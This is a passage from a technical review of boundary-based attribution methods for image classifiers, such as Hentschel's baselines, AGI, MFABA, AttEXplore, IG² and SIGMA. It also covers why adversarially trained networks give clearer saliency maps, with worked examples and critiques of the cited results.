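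Many inputs produce the average prediction, and Hentschel uses a group of them as baselines. The method weights each training example more heavily the closer its prediction is to neutral, and adjusts the weights so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral. It then computes IG from each example and averages the results. Every baseline is a real example, and the weights depend only on predictions, so changing the units of a feature has no effect.

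Hentschel's experiment on Shapley values shows why one point can be a poor substitute for a group. It used the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ with normally distributed features, for which the average prediction is 2. With a single artificial neutral point as the reference, the average attributions were 1.68 for x₁ and −1.62 for x₂. With 101 observed examples near the neutral prediction, they were 0.62 and −0.56. Both pairs add up to 0.06, so only the split between the features differs. The artificial point lay in a region with little data, and its position determined the split. BIG runs the same risk because it relies on one boundary point.

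On small images of handwritten digits, explanations based on Hentschel's neutral examples and on a black image shared only two or three of their five highest-ranked pixels for a typical image. Hentschel's method shared about four of five with IG from the average training image, and about as many with IG averaged over all training images as baselines. The comparison did not include the nearest boundary, but these results suggest that a black image is an unusually poor baseline, so beating it is a weak test for BIG.

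Hentschel's approach can also use the decision boundary. For "Why 5 rather than 9?", the reference would be real images whose logits for 5 and 9 are nearly equal and higher than those of the other digits. This would avoid both the invisible changes and the dependence on one point. However, an accurate classifier may be confident about almost all real images, leaving too few near the boundary, and the method would then have to include images farther from it.

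### Realistic counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues use a separate baseline for each input, as BIG does, but generate one that looks like a real image. For a scan that shows a disease, the baseline is a healthy version of the same scan. They call it a counterfactual because it shows what the scan might have looked like without the disease.

Their argument starts from a perfect counterfactual x*. Its prediction is neutral, it differs from the input only in a minimal set S of features responsible for the prediction, and the difference in output depends only on those features. Their first proposition is that IG from x* gives zero to every feature outside S and that the attributions inside S add up to the whole difference in output. This follows from the formula for IG, because the input and the baseline are equal outside S.

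The proposition shows how much the heatmap depends on the baseline. If the healthy scan differs from the original only in the diseased area, the heatmap can't highlight anything else, whatever the classifier's gradients are. The proposition assumes we already have a baseline that differs in the right places, but finding one is the difficult part.

The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. For any baseline b,

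||IG(x; b) − IG(x; x*)|| ≤ C × ||b − x*||.

The constant C grows with the distance from the input to x* and with the size and variability of the network's gradients. A baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error.

This limit applies to the worst case, so a closer baseline can still have a larger actual error. For example, a scan is usually much closer to its own healthy version than a black image is, so using the scan as its own baseline gives a lower error limit than using black. But IG from the scan to itself is zero for every pixel. The nearest boundary point is almost identical to the scan and has almost the same error limit. In such cases its limit is also lower than black's, but this doesn't show that its heatmap is useful.

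Geiger and colleagues generated the healthy scans in two ways. One compresses the scan into a short list of numbers, adjusts the numbers until the classifier outputs "healthy", and turns them back into an image. The other adds noise to the scan, then removes it with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) guided towards healthy images. The diffusion method doesn't use the classifier, so it can't exploit the classifier's weaknesses as an adversarial search does.

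On a synthetic dataset with a known perfect counterfactual, attributions became gradually worse as the baseline moved from that counterfactual to generated ones and then to an image of zeros. On three medical datasets, the generated baselines gave more faithful and more medically relevant attributions than standard ones. IG from the counterfactual also did better than using the counterfactual directly as the explanation, so the classifier's gradients added information beyond the generator's model of what a healthy image looks like.

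Using a generator makes the attributions depend on a second model. If the generator makes a healthy scan slightly brighter throughout, those differences enter the attributions too. If it leaves unchanged a sign of the disease that the classifier uses, the baseline and the input will match there and the heatmap will omit it. BIG avoids this because its baseline comes from the classifier alone. Using a generator also requires a clear alternative to the predicted class, such as "healthy" for a diseased scan, and a photograph of a fireboat has none.

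### Fitting a line to the local boundary

Another option is to keep the nearest boundary but examine more of it than a single point. *Decision Boundary Approximation* (Vlassopoulos, 2019) presents a method that does this for any two-class classifier. Like Wang and colleagues, Vlassopoulos starts from the premise that the decision boundary is the actual rule a classifier uses. The paper criticizes LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's predictions around the input, because that model may not describe the boundary if it lies some distance from the input.

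The method has three steps:

1. Find the boundary point closest to the input.
2. Generate artificial examples around that point, with equal numbers on each side of the boundary, and record the classifier's label for each.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, to these labels. Its weights are the explanation.

The weights approximate the normal vector of a patch of boundary, whereas BSM takes the gradient at one point. Using a patch helps at corners. For example, at the tip of the V in the worked example, a fitted line would run horizontally between the two segments. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works for classifiers without gradients.

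In Vlassopoulos' experiments, the method outperformed LIME on data with few features. On handwritten digits, its explanations could include blank pixels, which Vlassopoulos considers an advantage because a missing stroke can distinguish one digit from another.

Fitting a line doesn't solve the problems of units and ties, since the method still begins with the closest boundary point. It also adds a choice of how widely to spread the artificial examples. For the margin min(x₁, x₂) − 1/2 at (1, 1), if the search ends at (0.5, 1), the explanation depends on this spread. Examples within 0.1 of that point lie on both sides of only the segment where x₁ = 0.5, so x₁ gets all the weight. With a spread of 1, examples also lie on both sides of the segment where x₂ = 0.5, so x₂ gets some weight.

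High dimensionality is another obstacle. A logistic regression on all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture would need very many artificial examples to estimate each weight reliably. Vlassopoulos reduced the number of dimensions even for handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels.

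## Methods that follow a curved path to the boundary

BIG keeps only the endpoint of its adversarial search and draws a straight line from there to the input. Several other methods add up gradients along the whole search path.

### Adversarial gradient integration

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, treat a classification as many separate comparisons. To label a photograph "koala", a network has to tell it apart from every other class. Their method, adversarial gradient integration (AGI), explains these comparisons one at a time:

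1. Pick a rival class.
2. At the current point, which is the input at first, compute the gradients of the rival's probability and of the original class's probability.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the rival's gradient.
4. Multiply each pixel's move by the original class's gradient, reverse the sign, and add the result to that pixel's attribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network predicts the rival or the search reaches a step limit.
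6. Do the same for other rivals and add up the results.

With infinitely small steps, the attribution of feature j for one rival would be

AGIⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(γ(α))/∂γⱼ × γ′ⱼ(α) dα,

where f_c is the probability of the original class, γ is the path from the adversarial example to the input, and γ′ⱼ is the rate at which feature j changes along it. If γ is a straight line, this is the formula for IG.

Each ImageNet image has 999 rival classes, so Pan and colleagues sample 20 at random. They argue that a sample is enough because many comparisons rely on similar features, such as telling a cat from a Labrador and telling it from a shepherd dog. In their example, the heatmap became clearer as they went from one rival class to ten and changed little after that.

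The choice of rival can still change the map. For a photograph of a koala on a tree, the map for the rival "toilet tissue" highlighted only the koala, while the map for "polecat" also highlighted part of the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because polecats don't live in trees, though that is a guess about one image. Each map reflects a comparison with a different rival, and the total over 20 random rivals mixes these comparisons.

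Pan and colleagues add up the results for the rival classes because class probabilities always sum to 1. At any point, the gradient of the original class's probability therefore equals minus the sum of the rivals' gradients. But this identity holds only when all the gradients are taken at the same point, and the searches soon move to different points. Pan and colleagues therefore state as an assumption that the total explains the classification as a whole.

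### Where the search ends

AGI stops when the classifier predicts the chosen rival class, rather than looking for the nearest boundary. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the path may cross boundaries with several other classes before it reaches the chosen one.

The steps are also large. Pan and colleagues used 0.05 per pixel, which moves a 224 × 224 colour image a distance of about 19 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The boundary points that Wang and colleagues found for a standard ResNet-50 were only 0.55 away on average. The networks differ, but AGI's first step probably goes far past the nearest boundary for most images.

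The search can also get stuck, as DeepFool does in the worked example. It starts at (2, 1) with steps of 0.3, lowers x₁ to 0.2, and then alternates between x₁ = 0.2 and x₁ = −0.1 until it reaches the step limit.

Meanwhile, the attribution keeps growing. If we apply AGI's rule to the margin, each step adds 0.3 to x₁'s attribution, because the rule applies the slope at the start of a step to the whole step. After 20 steps the attribution is 6, although the margin has fallen by only 1.8. Pan and colleagues say that AGI satisfies completeness. That is true of the integral for a single rival, but large steps can make the computed sum very inaccurate.

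### Straight lines in the last hidden layer

Pan and colleagues agree with the inventors of IG that the path should be as short as possible, since a detour could bring in information about unrelated images. But they measure its length in the space of learned features at the network's last hidden layer, rather than in pixel space. A straight line in this feature space usually corresponds to a curve in pixel space.

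To find this curve, they note that each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden features. Its gradient with respect to those features is a constant vector w, so steepest ascent in the hidden layer follows a straight line. They then backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, and conclude that following it traces the matching curve.

This last step doesn't hold in general. Let J be the matrix of the hidden features' derivatives with respect to the pixels. A gradient step moves the pixels in the direction Jᵀw, which moves the hidden features in the direction JJᵀw. This direction is parallel to w only in special cases.

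For example, consider a network with hidden features h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂ + 3 ReLU(x₁ − 1), and a logit equal to h₁ + h₂. While x₁ is below 1, the input gradient is (1, 1), and following it increases both hidden features equally. Above 1, the gradient becomes (4, 1), and following it moves the hidden features in the direction (4, 13), so their path bends. To keep that path straight, the inputs would have to move in the direction (1, −2). AGI also departs from the argument by increasing a probability instead of a logit and by using only the signs of the gradient.

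AGI's path is therefore not, in general, the shortest one in the hidden layer. It may still be useful, but showing that requires experiments.

### The dispute over the path

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the path by keeping AGI's adversarial examples but replacing the curved paths with straight lines. In the heatmaps they show, high values are scattered across the image with straight lines and concentrated on the object with curved paths. They conclude that an unsuitable path can cause scattered heatmaps.

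This is weak evidence against BIG. It consists of example images, and a concentrated map isn't necessarily more accurate. The straight lines also started from AGI's distant endpoints, whereas BIG uses the closest boundary point it can find. A short line crosses fewer activation regions, so the gradients along it tend to vary less.

Wang and colleagues object that AGI's path is "usually extremely non-linear" and that its search alone often misses closer adversarial examples. Their own search results support the second objection. The first matters because AGI can give a nonzero attribution to a pixel that the search raises and later lowers to its original value, whereas BIG gives such a pixel zero.

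Zhu and colleagues, who developed the curved-path method MFABA, also object that some points on BIG's straight line may have a lower loss than the input and so don't represent progress towards a wrong label. They call these points non-aggressive and show cleaner heatmaps after removing them. However, completeness depends on every stretch of the line. If the loss falls by 1 and then rises by 3, leaving out the fall makes the attributions add up to 3, although the net change is 2.

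### Does a curved path break symmetry?

Wang and colleagues also argue that AGI should violate symmetry because its path is curved. Symmetry requires two interchangeable features to receive equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Wang and colleagues rely on a theorem by Sundararajan and colleagues that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry, but the theorem is false as stated.

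Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, gave a counterexample, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a particularly simple one. For two features between 0 and 1, it uses the path

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Two features with the same start and end values move together, so the path is straight and the method agrees with IG. If the features have to travel different distances, they move at different rates and the path bends. Symmetry says nothing about that case.

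IG and a method that follows a curved path can give quite different attributions. Take the function x₁ × x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0.5). IG gives each feature 0.25. The curved path (t, 0.5t^0.25) gives x₁ 0.4 and x₂ 0.1. Both methods preserve symmetry, and both pairs of attributions add up to 0.5. The 2023 paper shows that methods other than IG can satisfy even a stronger version of the symmetry axiom.

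Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and don't consider it a reason to abandon straight lines. They think using a curve requires a justification.

A path that depends on the network can also preserve symmetry. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) prove this for a method that moves the features with the smallest slopes first. They show that symmetry is preserved if interchangeable features have equal values at every point on the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses the same condition for another curved path.

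AGI meets this condition when the two features are interchangeable for both the original class and the rival. If they start with equal values, their gradients are equal, so every step moves them by the same amount. The exception is at a crease, where the gradient is undefined and the software has to choose a slope, but this can cause the same problem for IG. Wang and colleagues' example of an asymmetric path raises one feature all the way before the other, which a gradient search would not do when the two slopes are equal.

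A curved-path search can treat similar features more evenly than BIG. For the earlier margin (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) at the input (0.50, 0.49), BIG assigns all the attribution to the larger feature. Very small signed steps instead raise both features equally until the path reaches the boundary at (1, 0.99). The resulting attributions are (0.29, 0.28), and swapping the two feature values barely changes them. However, this boundary point is 0.71 from the input, while BIG's is 0.50 away.

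### MFABA

MFABA also follows an adversarial search, but it doesn't choose a rival. It climbs the loss L, stops as soon as the predicted class changes, and reuses the gradients it computed on the way. If the search visits the points x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, with x₀ as the input, the attribution of feature i is

MFABAᵢ = Σ ½ × (∂L(xⱼ)/∂xᵢ + ∂L(xⱼ₊₁)/∂xᵢ) × (xⱼ₊₁,ᵢ − xⱼ,ᵢ),

summed from j = 0 to n − 1. This is the trapezoidal rule applied to each step, which Zhu and colleagues derive from a second-order Taylor expansion. The attributions approximately add up to L(xₙ) − L(x₀), the rise in the loss.

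Averaging corrects AGI's error in the worked example. When the search jumps between x₁ = 0.2 and x₁ = −0.1, the slopes at the two ends are 1 and −1, so their average is zero and the jump adds nothing to the total. After 20 steps the total is 1.8, which equals the fall in the margin. But the search is still stuck and never reaches the boundary.

Zhu and colleagues compared MFABA with a version that uses only the gradient at the start of each step. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, averaging cut the error in the total from 0.26 to 0.012. (Their printed formula, the ratio of the attributions' sum to the change in loss, would be 1 for a perfect method, so the figures presumably measure the distance from 1.)

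A search usually takes 3 to 10 steps. Zhu and colleagues describe two kinds of steps. The "smooth" version moves every pixel by the same amount, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.71. The "sharp" version moves pixels in proportion to their gradients.

They attribute probabilities instead of logits because a class can stop being the predicted one even as its logit rises. In their example, the logits of classes A, B and C change from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction changes from C to B, but C's logit rises by 0.05, so its attributions would add up to −0.05, as if the features had counted against C. The softmax probability of C falls from 35.6% to 33.8%, so attributions for the probability have a positive total.

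Using probabilities doesn't always solve the problem. If the probabilities of classes A, B and C change from (0.35, 0.29, 0.36) to (0.50, 0.05, 0.45), A overtakes C even though C's probability has risen. This can happen only when C starts below 50%, because a class that has lost its lead can't have more than half the probability. The margin between C and the class that overtakes it always falls, so the margin is the safer choice.

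MFABA stops just after the first label change it detects, so its path is less likely than AGI's to pass through several classes. The endpoint lies beyond a boundary, but not necessarily the nearest one, because increasing the loss doesn't minimise distance and the method doesn't search for a closer boundary point afterwards.

### Searching for boundaries that several models share

Training images usually lie far from decision boundaries, so the exact position of a network's boundary may depend partly on chance during training. In AttEXplore, Zhu, Chen and colleagues therefore borrow from transferable attacks, which are methods for finding adversarial examples that fool several models at once.

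At each step, AttEXplore makes 20 altered copies of the current image. For each copy, it adds noise, uses a discrete cosine transform to split the image into coarse and fine patterns, rescales the patterns at random and turns them back into an image. It then averages the copies' gradients, moves each pixel according to the sign of its average gradient, and multiplies the move by that average to obtain the attribution.

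The copies are meant to imitate slightly different models. For a linear score with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 4), setting either the first weight or the first input to zero lowers the score from 11 to 8. This equivalence is exact for one weighted sum, but changing a weight in a deep network affects each input differently, so the copies only roughly imitate other models.

AttEXplore's attributions may not add up to the change in output along the path, because the gradients come from the altered copies. The search runs for a fixed number of steps, ten in the main experiments, whether or not the label has changed. It isn't designed to find the nearest boundary of the network being explained, and a boundary that several models share may reveal little about what is specific to that network.

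Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, extend the method to AttEXplore++ by trying other transferable attacks. They select one that combines momentum with integrated gradients for some networks and one that compares gradients at neighbouring points for others. They deliberately continue past the boundary, where the label changes, because they say the extra steps make an adversarial example more likely to fool other models.

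### Moving towards another image

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses a real image from another class as a reference to direct the search. It changes the input step by step so that its representation in the last hidden layer approaches that of the reference. The endpoint becomes the baseline, and the method adds up the original class's gradients along the path. At each step, a pixel's attribution is therefore the product of two gradients, one for the original class and one for the distance to the reference.

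The function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3) illustrates the benefit of a curved path. On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG gives x₂ no credit. The IG² path first lowers x₁ until the two terms are equal, then lowers both features and ends at (0, 1), so x₂ gets part of the credit.

In IG², Zhuo and Ge deliberately allow larger changes than reaching the nearest boundary would require, because they consider the smallest adversarial change unrealistic. They say their endpoint stays close to real images of the other class, but the search only matches hidden features and has no term that keeps the image realistic. The result also depends on which reference image the user picks.

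### SIGMA

*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMA, a method that works without a reference image or a rival class. SIGMA randomly shifts each pixel up or down, applies the opposite shifts to the same image, and measures the predicted class's probability in both cases. The difference gives a rough estimate of which direction lowers the probability. SIGMA takes a step in that direction and repeats the process until the probability is below 1%. Its heatmaps average the results from seven such paths.

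SIGMA computes an ordinary gradient map gₖ after each step and rescales it so that its entries add up to the drop in probability:

contribution of step k = gₖ × (f(xₖ₋₁) − f(xₖ)) / (sum of the entries of gₖ).

This guarantees that the attributions add up to the total drop, but the same would be true of any set of maps whose entries don't sum to zero, including random ones. The formula also doesn't account for how much each pixel changed. It matches the path integral of AGI and IG if every pixel changes by the same amount in the same direction, which doesn't happen in a random search.

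Dividing by the sum can make the result unstable. If the probability drops by 0.1, the gradient map (1, −0.99) becomes (10, −9.9), while the almost identical map (0.99, −1) becomes (−9.9, 10). Averaging over steps and paths may dampen such swings, but the formula doesn't prevent them.

SIGMA's path crosses the model's decision boundary and continues, although Henry and colleagues describe it as following the boundary. With two classes, the boundary is at a probability of 50%, far above the 1% at which SIGMA stops. With a thousand classes, a class could in principle still have the highest probability at less than 1%, but only if every other class scored even lower. For a goldfish, Henry and colleagues show endpoints that the network labels as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark and a hammerhead. None of these endpoints lies near real images of its new class in the network's feature space.

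## Adversarially trained networks, where gradients and boundaries agree

Boundary-based methods search for the decision boundary because the gradient at the input may not point toward it. Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces this mismatch by changing the network, so that the gradient at an input is close to the gradient at the nearest boundary point. They think this explains why robust models have clearer saliency maps.

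### Clearer maps

Saliency maps of ordinary image classifiers usually look like scattered noise, while those of robust models tend to show recognisable structures from the image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness. *Secure Diagnostics* (2025) reports that robust models' maps of X-rays similarly highlight bones and fracture lines.

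People rate saliency maps from robust models more highly than those from ordinary models. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed saliency maps of small images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map sufficiently explained the decision was 2.08 for ordinary models and 2.99 for robust ones. Average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary models and 3.08 for robust ones. Participants often described the robust models' maps as sharper but incomplete.

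A clear map can still be inaccurate. Bhusal and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much accuracy fell, giving larger falls higher scores. For saliency maps, adversarial training barely changed this score on three datasets (0.22 to 0.21, 0.20 to 0.23, and 0.13 to 0.13). For IG with a zero baseline, the score rose on two of the three.

### A limit on the gap

Wang and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 limits how far the gradient at the input can be from the gradient at the boundary. Let g(x) be the saliency map at x, and suppose that for every point z within a distance δ of x,

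||g(z) − g(x)|| ≤ λ × ||z − x||.

The number λ limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance from x. Let x′ be the nearest boundary point, no more than δ away, and let n be the normal vector there. The proposition states that

||n − g(x)|| ≤ λ × ||x′ − x||.

Wang and colleagues define n as the gradient at x′, so n = g(x′), and the proposition follows from substituting x′ for z in the assumption. If g is the gradient of a single logit, n may not be perpendicular to the boundary, as with BSM. In that case, the proposition limits only the difference between two gradients of that logit.

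The limit can be very loose in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps at the walls between activation regions. At (2, 1) in the worked example, the margin's gradient is (1, 0). It becomes (1, −4) beyond the wall one unit away, so λ must be at least 4. The nearest boundary point is about 1.70 away, so with λ = 4 the limit on the gap is about 6.8. The actual gap is 4, which is four times the length of the gradient at the input. At (2, 1.99), the wall is only 0.01 away, so λ must be at least 400 and the limit rises to about 295, although the gap is still 4.

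Adversarial training also moves the boundary farther away, which raises the limit unless λ falls by at least the same factor. Given the distances the boundary search found, ℓ2 training would have to reduce λ to about a fifth of its value on ImageNet and a ninth on CIFAR-10 to keep the limit the same. Wang and colleagues expect λ to fall because earlier research connects stable predictions with stable attributions, but the proposition doesn't prove that it will.

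Bhusal and colleagues provide some support. When they added random noise to images without changing the predicted class, robust models' attribution maps kept more of their structure than ordinary models' maps. Robust models did worse on all three datasets on a second measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. The first result matters more here because λ concerns distance in the input. The second measure can also get worse because a robust model's logits change less.

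### One smoothed layer

Theorem 3.3 concerns randomized smoothing, a different way to make a classifier robust. This method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the label that the network predicts most often. For one-layer networks where each logit is ReLU(w·x), the theorem bounds the difference between the smoothed network's gradients at any two points with the same smoothed label. The difference is at most λ, where λ is now a number that falls as σ grows.

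The proof uses the average logit under the noise instead of the most frequent label. Let u = w·x, and let s = σ||w||, the standard deviation of the noise after multiplication by the weights. The average logit is then

y = u × Φ(u/s) + s × φ(u/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the normal probability used in GELU. Differentiating with respect to the input gives

g(x) = Φ(u/s) × w.

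The gradients at two points can therefore differ only in the factor Φ(u/s). As σ grows, u/s approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/2, so the gradient approaches w/2 at every point.

For example, take w = (3, 4) and two points where u is 0 and 2.

| Noise σ | Gradient where u = 0 | Gradient where u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1.5, 2) | (2.93, 3.91) |
| 2 | (1.5, 2) | (1.74, 2.32) |

More noise brings the lengths closer together, but the gradients point in the same direction in both rows. This model can't reproduce the problem in deep networks, where the gradient can change direction between the input and the boundary. The nearest boundary also has no special role in the result, because all gradients of the logit converge to the same vector.

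That vector need not be perpendicular to a boundary either. Suppose a smoothed ReLU layer has the weights of the earlier "cat" and "fox" logits, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every gradient of the "cat" logit then points along (1, 1), while the normal vector of the boundary points along (0, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees no matter how much noise we add.

Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit that takes distance into account. For a single-layer model H(w·x) with a smooth activation function H, they prove that

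||g(x′) − g(x)|| ≤ (largest |H″|) × ||w||² × ||x′ − x||,

where H″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply H bends. For the smoothed ReLU, its largest value is about 0.4/(σ||w||). The gap is therefore at most 0.4 × ||w||/σ times the distance, which supplies the λ that Proposition 3.2 assumes. But this formula too is limited to one layer.

For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues rely on an experiment. They smoothed ResNet-50 with SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image, and compared the result at the input with the result at the boundary. They report that the two become more similar as σ increases from 0.15 to 0.35. But they measured similarity by straight-line distance, which also falls because averaging gradients that point in different directions produces a shorter vector.

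### Measuring the agreement

Wang and colleagues also compared ordinary and boundary-based attributions in standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 models. The table gives the average straight-line distances between the attributions.

| Images and model | Saliency map and BSM | IG and BIG | IG and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 31.22 | 28.20 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (ℓ2, 0.5) | 1.23 | 2.73 | 1.43 |
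| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 17.07 | 13.52 |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ2, 3.0) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 1.61 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

The distances are much smaller in the robust models, but smaller gradients alone could cause this. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 0.02 would divide every distance in its row by 50 without changing any predictions or boundaries. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that adversarial training does shrink gradients, lowering the sum of the absolute values of their entries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

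The distances between IG and BIG are especially hard to interpret. IG from a black image multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, whereas BIG multiplies its average gradient by a change too small to see. BIG's values are therefore probably tiny compared with IG's, and the distance between them may mostly measure the size of IG's values.

The cosine distance avoids this problem because it depends only on direction. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Wang and colleagues' conference slides give cosine distances for the saliency map and BSM, but not for IG and BIG.

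| Images | Standard model | Robust model | Equivalent angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 56° and 18° |
| ImageNet | 0.28 | 0.13 | 44° and 30° |

The gradients at the input and at the boundary point in more similar directions in the robust models. On ImageNet, the improvement is far smaller than the twentyfold drop in straight-line distance suggests, and the standard model's gradients were already fairly similar to those at the boundary. Still, the robust model's gradient turned less between the input and the boundary, even though its boundary was almost five times as far away.

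These figures measure how much the gradient of the predicted class's logit changes direction between the input and the boundary, but not whether it is perpendicular to the boundary. In a linear model with ten classes, the cosine distance would be exactly zero, even though the gradient of one logit generally isn't perpendicular to the boundary. Repeating the measurement with the gradient of the margin would test the claim directly.

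Etmann and colleagues used margins to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, not its direction. For each image, they divided the margin with each rival class by the length of that margin's gradient and took the smallest result as the estimate. On 1,000 images each from ImageNet and a set of handwritten digits, the estimate correlated strongly with the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gradient at the input is therefore a good guide to the boundary's distance, at least in the networks they tested, which they had trained with a penalty on large gradients.

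### Does the agreement make maps clearer?

If agreement with the boundary makes saliency maps clearer, images with better agreement should have better maps. Wang and colleagues tested this in the standard ResNet-50, using four measures of how well an attribution picks out the object inside a hand-drawn box. They calculated the correlation between each measure and the agreement across images.

| Attributions compared | Overlap with the box | Share of positive attribution inside the box | Positive share of attribution within the box | Concentration |
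|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map and BSM | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| IG and BIG | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| IG and AGI | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

On the first two measures, better agreement tends to accompany better localization, but even the highest correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between images. The other correlations are mostly near zero or negative. Wang and colleagues again measured agreement by straight-line distance, so an image with small gradients counts as having good agreement.

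BSM offers a more direct test because it takes its gradient at the boundary. If a standard model's saliency maps are noisy only because the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the boundary, BSM's maps should be clear. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a standard model, however, BSM localized objects about as well as the ordinary saliency map did. They see this as support for their view that one boundary segment is too few. Alternatively, the gradients at a standard model's boundary may themselves be noisy. Adversarial training would then make the maps clearer by changing the boundary as well as by making the gradient at the input agree with it.

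Even when the gradient and the boundary's normal vector agree perfectly, the attribution can credit irrelevant features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a dataset with ten features. In each example, one of the first five features is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are zero. A linear classifier gets every example right, but its gradient has the same weight on all five features that can carry the label. The normal vector of its boundary is identical, so BIG also divides the score equally among the five. IG from zero does better here because it assigns all the credit to the one nonzero feature.

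An adversarially trained network with one hidden layer highlighted the right feature in each example, while a standard network of the same design did not, although it is flexible enough to do so. The linear classifier's gradients already agree perfectly with its boundary, so better agreement can't explain the robust network's advantage over it.

### What robust models respond to

Several other explanations concern what robust models learn. According to Wang and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that ordinary networks use "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but whose meaning changes with an imperceptible change to the image. A robust model can't rely on such patterns, so its gradients concentrate on parts of the image that people recognise. This is compatible with the geometric explanation, because a network that ignores these patterns will also have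 different boundaries.

Shah and colleagues tested whether gradients mark the pixels that are informative about the class. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked ones. They then trained a new network on each. If the gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

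For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For robust models, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, and training against larger changes to the images widened the difference.

A second experiment used images in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

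When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They suggest that a standard network's gradient marks places where useful features appear in other images, which they call feature leakage. Leakage makes sense because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a change, and a digit-like change in the other block could affect the output even though that block contains no digit. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses the leakage.

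### Gradients that resemble the image

Etmann and colleagues propose that robust models' maps are clearer because the gradient resembles the image. They measure the resemblance by

alignment = |x·g| / ||g||,

where g is the gradient. For a linear classifier with score w·x, this is exactly the distance to the boundary. With w = (3, 4), the inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. The first is parallel to w and lies 5 units from the boundary, while the second lies only 3 units away.

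In a ReLU network, the margin in an activation region is g·x + h, so the constant h weakens the connection between boundary distance and alignment. The distance predicted from this formula is at most the alignment plus |h|/||g||. If h is small, the boundary can be far away only when the gradient resembles the image.

To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on large gradients. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. But they found no visible correlation between the two for individual images, so the explanation holds for differences between models but can't be used to predict which images will have clear maps. Alignment also depends on how we encode the image. For example, adding a constant to every pixel value changes it even if we adjust the network to give the same predictions.

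Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They call a network "normal-aligned" if its gradients at each training example are multiples of that example. The term does not refer to the normal vector of a boundary. They prove that, when the data are too sparse to reveal any structure connecting the training examples, such networks are as robust as possible around those examples, given a limit on the constant relative to the gradient.

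A gradient that exactly copied a photograph would highlight a bright sky as strongly as a bright object in front of it. Resemblance to the image can therefore explain why a map looks less noisy, but not why it highlights the object more than the background.

### Changes that leave real images behind

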